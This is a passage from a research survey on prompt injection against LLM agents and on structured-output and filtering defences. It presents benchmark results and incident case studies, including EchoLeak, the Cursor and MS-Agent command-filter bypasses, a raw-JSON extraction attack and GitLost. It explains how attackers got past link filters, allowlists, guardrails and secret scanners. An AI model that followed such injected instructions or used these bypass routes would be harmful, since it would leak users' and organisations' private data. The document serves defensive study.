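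A label can reveal private data without copying it. In a separate test with the two DeepSeek models, the customer's income was $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, and the output included a product tier. If each income had its own tier, the tier would reveal log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information about income. The tier was "standard" in all 60 calls where the rule prohibited using income, and it followed income in all 30 calls where the rule allowed it. The models could therefore have leaked income through the tier, but they showed no sign of doing so against the rule.

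Removing unnecessary fields from the schema is an easy way to reduce leaks, although a free-text field can still hold any of the four details. Dong and colleagues also propose a monitor written in ordinary code. It records each protected value's source and its permitted purposes, recipients and fields, then blocks any call that breaks those conditions. In a check on prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all 3 permitted ones. This confirms that the code applies its rules but doesn't show how well it would work on a model's own varied output.

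The monitor recognises exact values and conversions that the developer has registered. An attacker can evade it by getting the model to rephrase the data, for example by writing "a woman in her forties" instead of giving an age. Human approval can help if the reviewer notices that the phrase reveals something private. The design ties each approval to a hash of the complete call, so changing any argument afterwards cancels the approval.

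### Rewriting attacks that had stopped working

Standard benchmarks contain relatively few attacks that change only the content of an output. Chang and colleagues tested whether this makes defences look stronger than they are. They took the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and chose one attack at random for each. A language model then rewrote each case so that the attack had three properties:

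- It stayed on the subject of the user's task.
- It changed only a tool's arguments or the text of the answer.
- It took effect only under a stated condition, such as a particular request from the user.

The original attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, even with no defence. The table shows the results for the rewritten cases.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
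| None | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| MELON | 8 of 40 | 20.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions. Under attack, the agent still completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor, compared with 40% with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL. MELON compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request, so an attack that waits for a particular request can stay inactive during the comparison.

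With 40 cases and a measured rate of 17.5%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%, and the results for MELON and no defence differ by only one case. The team changed three properties together and could also alter the user's task, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. It does show that a current model's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks doesn't hold for attacks that leave the user's task largely intact.

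### Whether a false statement is an injection

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker who only supplies false information has carried out a prompt injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reserves the term indirect prompt injection for instructions in external content, and classes a wrong tool-call argument caused by false information as misinformation. In the DataFilter paper, an attack succeeds if the model treats the injected text as an instruction to follow, which on AgentDojo means making a malicious tool call. The typed-handoff experiments likewise excluded inputs that only supply false information.

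FactAuthBench counts any executed call that contains the value the attacker wanted as a successful attack. *CounterSteer* (2026) also counts attacker-chosen content in an argument that the attacker targeted. But if injected text leaks into another legitimate call that the attacker wasn't targeting, *CounterSteer* records the leak as contamination and leaves it out of the attack success rate.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice using the account number on file, and a hostile email contains a different number. The table shows how three possible runs score under two rules, one that requires the model to follow an instruction and one based only on the outcome.

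| The email | The payment | Success under the instruction rule | Success under the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the false number as a fact | Goes to the attacker | No | Yes |
| Orders the agent to use the false number | Goes to the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Orders the agent to use the false number | Goes to the supplier | No | No |

Suppose a test has 50 emails with a false statement and 50 with an order, and a defence stops every order but no false statement, so the company loses 50 payments. Researchers who use the instruction rule would leave out the false statements and report 0 successes in 50, or 0%. Under the outcome rule, the same runs give 50 successes in 100, or 50%.

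The narrower rule is useful because it isolates a weakness peculiar to language models, whereas a false account number could also deceive a human clerk. But even that rule depends on context. Chang and colleagues point out that a sentence in a document asking the reader to send a report to a certain address is merely content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user has told the agent to follow the document.

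The outcome rule is more useful for judging a format defence, because a grammar or validator treats a wrong value the same way whether an injected instruction or a false statement produced it. A study that uses the instruction rule can still be informative if it reports the rate for false statements separately.

The definition of prompt injection can greatly affect how many résumés are counted as attacks. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. More than 90% of these contained no explicit instruction, so the rate would fall to about 0.1% or less under the definition in *AgentSafeEvo*. Barach draws the line at visibility, covering hidden text but treating false claims in plain view as a "truthfulness problem".

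According to Barach, the measurements on real résumés also suggest that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many screening systems parse a résumé into structured fields before scoring it. A résumé schema has a field for degrees but none for an order to award top marks. If a test counted only instructions, the schema would appear to stop the attack, even though a false degree would still pass through and raise the candidate's score. To catch the false degree, the employer would have to check it with the university, and the candidate would then need to forge the university's record too.

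## Evidence from deployed systems and security incidents

Apart from the count of hidden text in real résumés, the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the attacks and know how many they ran. A report on a deployed product can show that a failure happens in practice and identify the step where a check let the attack through. It can't give an attack success rate, because nobody counts the hostile emails that the product handled without harm or that a filter blocked unnoticed. Most of these reports come from security firms, which publish their successful attacks and often sell a remedy.

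Most published cases are demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft (2026) observed real attempts in public code repositories that use AI assistants from several vendors. In one case, the attacker put the instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser hides but a model receives with the rest of the text.

The useful details in each case are which input was untrusted, what the model produced, which check was applied to the output and why the output passed it.

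### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot send out confidential material. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, without clicking on anything. The flaw was catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

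The email was the untrusted input. What left the model was an answer in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It contained an image whose web address included the stolen data, and the program displaying the answer sent that data out when it tried to load the image. Three checks should have prevented this:

- *A classifier on incoming text.* Microsoft used it to detect injections, but the attackers phrased the email as a routine business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
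- *A filter on links in the answer.* Markdown allows an author to write an address inside a link or list it separately and refer to it. The filter removed only the first form, while the display program accepted both.
- *A list of approved sites for images.* One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The display program contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

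The link filter failed because it used a narrower definition of a link than the display program did. If Microsoft had built the filter on the display program's own parser, the filter would have found both forms. The list of approved sites failed for a different reason, because it covered the first destination of the data but not the last.

A web address can also carry a lot of data, since 500 characters from an alphabet of 64 hold 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of ordinary text. Showing answers as plain text, escaped for the browser, would have closed this route. Copilot would have lost its clickable links, but ordinary code could have added links to internal documents from the company's own index.

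Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the flaw in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Most of those earlier cases needed the victim to click a link.

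Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between external and internal text could have blocked the attack. They suggest enclosing external text in tags and instructing the model not to obey the text inside them, but this remedy looks weak because adaptive attacks have defeated similar delimiters. They also recommend stricter limits on the sites that the display program may contact, which would hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

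### Command filters in MS-Agent and Cursor

Coding agents often have a shell tool, which runs text commands on a computer. Because these commands are free text in a very powerful language, developers try to validate them before they run. A *denylist* rejects commands that match known dangerous patterns, and an *allowlist* accepts only commands that someone has approved. Official advisories from early 2026 describe a failure of each.

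MS-Agent is a framework from the ModelScope project for building agents. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that an attacker could put a malicious command in a document or code that the agent was going to analyse, and the agent might then forward the command to its shell tool. MS-Agent checked each command against a denylist of regular expressions, but a shell accepts many spellings of the same command, so an attacker could use an encoded or obfuscated version that the patterns missed. The command would then run with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process.

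CVE-2026-2256 is a command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received neither a statement nor a patch when it published its advisory on 2 March. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged exploitation to be at the proof-of-concept stage, according to GCVE's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026).

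CERT/CC recommends replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist and running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. An allowlist is safer because leaving out a harmless command makes the agent somewhat less useful, while leaving a dangerous pattern out of a denylist creates a vulnerability. But Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, already had an allowlist.

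Cursor's users can put commands on an allowlist so that the agent runs them without asking each time. According to the official description in Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), before version 2.3 the agent could also run certain shell built-ins (commands the shell carries out itself) that were not on the list. A prompt injection could use them to change environment variables, settings that other programs read when they start, and so change how a trusted command behaved. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) classifies the flaw partly as external control of a configuration setting. The flaw's severity score was 9.2 out of 10.

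*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. The agent had changed the settings beforehand, so the harmful step could be an ordinary command that the developer had approved. A careful reviewer who saw only that command would have found nothing wrong.

The Cursor flaw exposes a gap in the worst-case formula for a single reply, max harm(*y*). An agent produces a sequence of outputs, and each can change the conditions under which the next one runs. The relevant quantity is therefore

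max harm(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ) over all sequences in which every *y*ᵢ passes the validator.

Two commands that are harmless alone can cause harm when run in sequence. Covering the built-ins closes one gap, but any permitted command that writes a file or changes a setting may affect a later one. Cursor's developers seem to have accepted this limit. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), they responded to an earlier finding by calling the allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommending a sandbox.

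A narrower design would give the agent no shell. The agent would choose an operation such as "run the tests" and supply a file name, and ordinary code would start the right program with that name as a separate argument. This fixes the structure of the command in advance, as a parameterised query does. But it also removes much of the flexibility that makes a shell useful to a coding agent, and the tests may still run hostile code from the repository.

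### A support assistant that revealed its data in JSON

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an attack on a customer-support assistant by El Yadini and colleagues at the security firm Quarkslab, who had permission to test a client's pre-production system. They acted as users, so the untrusted input was the chat message itself, whereas in the previous cases the attacker hid text in material that the system would later read.

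The assistant's system prompt told it to refuse questions about itself. The team's first 129 attempts asked for such information in various disguises, and all failed. They then stopped asking about the assistant and asked for answers in a particular format. The first of these attempts failed too, but attempt 131 produced a leak. When the team asked an ordinary support question and requested raw JSON instead of prose, the reply could include:

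- the names of tools and the arguments the assistant had passed to them
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures for support staff
- the structure of the system, which routed questions between several agents
- the output of the assistant's own safety classifier

The system prompt never leaked. The assistant's instruction guarded against questions on a forbidden subject, but these requests were about a permitted one. No code checked the model's output before the web service returned it unchanged.

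A tester who stopped after 129 attempts would have reported an attack success rate of zero. More attempts of the same kind would not have revealed the weakness, and the same was true in the tests of StruQ.

To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a reconstruction, a mock health insurer's assistant with five agents, four tools and four invented procedures. It uses GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used. He notes that the reconstruction is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds.

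The attack could use JSON because the user chose the format. If the operator had imposed a schema with a single text field for the reply, the grammar would have blocked a free-standing JSON object, but the model could have placed the same object inside that field. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only fix that holds. Filtering would have helped, but a filter that recognises tool arguments or document metadata may miss the same facts in paraphrase. Keeping internal procedures and classifier results out of the model's context would remove the need to filter them, but the assistant may need a procedure to answer the customer.

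### GitHub's separation of requests from actions

GitHub, a service for storing code and discussing changes to it, has built a product around validated output. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a model can respond when someone opens an issue, which is a public report or request attached to a code repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that the agent may try to misuse every channel it has. A typical run has six steps:

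1. Software cleans the text of the issue. It converts HTML tags into a harmless form, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long texts.
2. The agent runs behind a firewall with permission to read repositories but not to change them. To request a change, it submits structured data, such as the name of an operation with a title and a body.
3. The software stores the requests until the agent has finished.
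4. A second model examines the stored requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy, and returns a verdict of pass or fail.
5. Ordinary code enforces the permitted types and numbers of operations and removes unwanted patterns, such as web addresses, from their text.
6. A separate job, which has permission to write, carries out the remaining requests.

By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows only one comment and one new issue per run, but the workflow's author can raise these limits. If an operation fails, any operation that depends on it doesn't run. The author can also allow much riskier operations, including merging code into the repository, and whether human review is required depends on the settings.

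This design provides a guarantee if the isolation holds and the author hasn't given the agent write permission by another route. GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify a repository. The agent can only submit a request, and code checks whether that kind of request is permitted. The document excludes covert channels, in which an agent leaks information through its choice of permitted actions, and warns that overly permissive settings can undermine security.

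The guarantee does not cover what the agent writes in a permitted field. The body of a new issue can be 20 to 65,000 characters long. At the maximum length, printable ASCII text can carry about 427,000 bits, some 325 times as much as the triage assistant's summary. Even with links and recognisable secrets removed, the body could still contain most of a private document.

The second model is supposed to check the content. By default it uses the same underlying model as the agent, with a different prompt, so an injection that works on the agent and reaches its output may influence the check too.

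### GitLost

In July 2026, the security firm Noma published *GitLost*, in which Levi describes an attack on an agent workflow. The workflow read an issue when someone assigned it, then replied with a public comment. The workflow's author had also given the agent read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The untrusted input was a GitHub issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It led the agent to fetch an introductory file from a private repository and post its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi found by repeated testing that a small change of wording got past them. The attacker needed no account within the organisation and no programming skill. Noma's published evidence comes from reproducing the attack on its own repositories.

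The comment complied with the structural rules because it was one operation of a permitted type, in the right place. An ordinary introductory file also need not contain a password or a suspicious link. The output was valid but harmful, since the agent put private data in a legitimate field. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* lists as a benefit of the design that compromising the agent yields only read access, but read access and one public comment were enough for this attack.

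Commentators disagreed about who was at fault for the GitHub agent's leak. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treated the workflow as misconfigured. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, reported that GitHub later updated its documentation, while Noma maintained that the design flaw remained.

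Code can't fix the model's susceptibility to the request, but it could have stopped this leak by limiting the agent to the repository where the issue appeared. It could also have applied a FIDES-style label, so that after the agent read a private file, nothing it wrote could go to a public page without approval. GitHub had announced in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Such a rule would also block legitimate workflows that publish summaries of private work, unless a person or trusted code released the text.

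Other agents on GitHub have leaked credentials through permitted channels. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported in April 2026 that researchers had extracted credentials from Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents through comments and code changes, in one case by encoding the credentials to evade a secret scanner.

### What vendors and security bodies promise

Guidance on structured output looks contradictory until one separates claims about format from claims about attacks. The table compares the main positions.

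| Source | Recommendation | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation | Use constrained decoding for a supported part of JSON Schema, and check for refusals | Guarantees the format of a completed reply |
| Google Cloud's documentation for Claude models | Use the same feature, without relying on it for numeric or length limits | Covers only the supported format rules |
| OWASP, as cited by Reddy and Gujral | Don't rely on schema validation to stop prompt injection | No reliable protection |
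| Microsoft | Treat a workflow as high-risk if it combines untrusted text with secrets, file access or outside communication | One part of a wider assessment of risk |
| GitHub | Accept only structured requests, and let a separate job carry them out | Prevents direct writes, within several layers of defence |
| CERT/CC | Use allowlists, sandboxes and minimal permissions | Several measures together |

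Anthropic's and OWASP's positions are compatible, because a reply can match its schema while following an attacker's instruction. Reddy and Gujral, citing OWASP, explain that natural language is too flexible for a schema to validate. This applies to the incoming email and to free-text fields. A schema can validate a Boolean, but this doesn't reveal an attacker's influence because both values are legitimate.

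On its page about read permissions, GitHub writes that safe outputs provide "critical safety guarantees", including a defence against prompt injection. Its architecture document is more exact about which actions the design prevents. A developer who read only the first page might assume that a public comment was safe regardless of what the agent had read.

Microsoft's advice is more about which powers a system combines than about the format of its output, and it fits GitLost well. The vulnerable workflow processed issues that anyone could write, had access to private files and could publish a comment. Removing any one of these powers would have prevented the leak. By the same test, Copilot was high-risk before the EchoLeak fix, since it read outside email, had access to internal documents and displayed answers that could trigger requests to other servers.

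### Comparison with the experiments

The failures in these products resemble results from controlled tests, although the tests used different software.

| Case | What the check covered | What it left out | Closest experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak's link filter | One form of link | Another form with the same effect | Altered headings fooled an undefended Llama-7B 61% to 92% of the time |
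| MS-Agent | Known dangerous spellings | Other spellings of a command | The same result |
| Cursor | Each command by name | Settings left by earlier commands | CaMeL's retry loop leaked information from one attempt to the next |
| Support assistant | The subject of the question | The content of the reply | The strictest privacy rule in a prompt still allowed leaks in 8 of 30 sessions |
| GitLost | The type and number of actions | The source of the text | JSON formatting alone let 28.3% of budget-leak attacks succeed in OpenClaw |

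GitLost is especially similar to the OpenClaw experiment, where the budget leak stopped completely only when a separate agent read the hostile email. In GitLost, GitHub had separated the agent from the permission to write, but the agent still read the hostile issue directly, without a quarantined model to read it on its behalf, and chose what the writing job would publish.

The cases also support the experimenters' warning about fixed attacks. Levi and El Yadini both changed their approach after refusals, and their successful requests avoided the crude orders that standard benchmarks repeat. EchoLeak's email resembled business correspondence, much as the rewritten AgentDojo attacks stayed on the subject of the user's task.

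The incidents exposed faults that most of the experiments could not have found. For example, AgentDojo's simulated workspaces wouldn't register data that escapes when a real browser loads an image. A test that scores each tool call separately can miss a harmless-looking command that changes a later one. Developers need to test the whole product, including the display program, the shell and the network rules, assuming that an attacker controls the model's output.

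None of these cases involved an output restricted to numbers and labels. This is weak evidence that such outputs are safe, because an attack on them would be hard to notice. Anyone can see a stolen file in a public comment, but a false priority score of 98 looks like an ordinary model error. The company would probably correct the queue and never report an attack.
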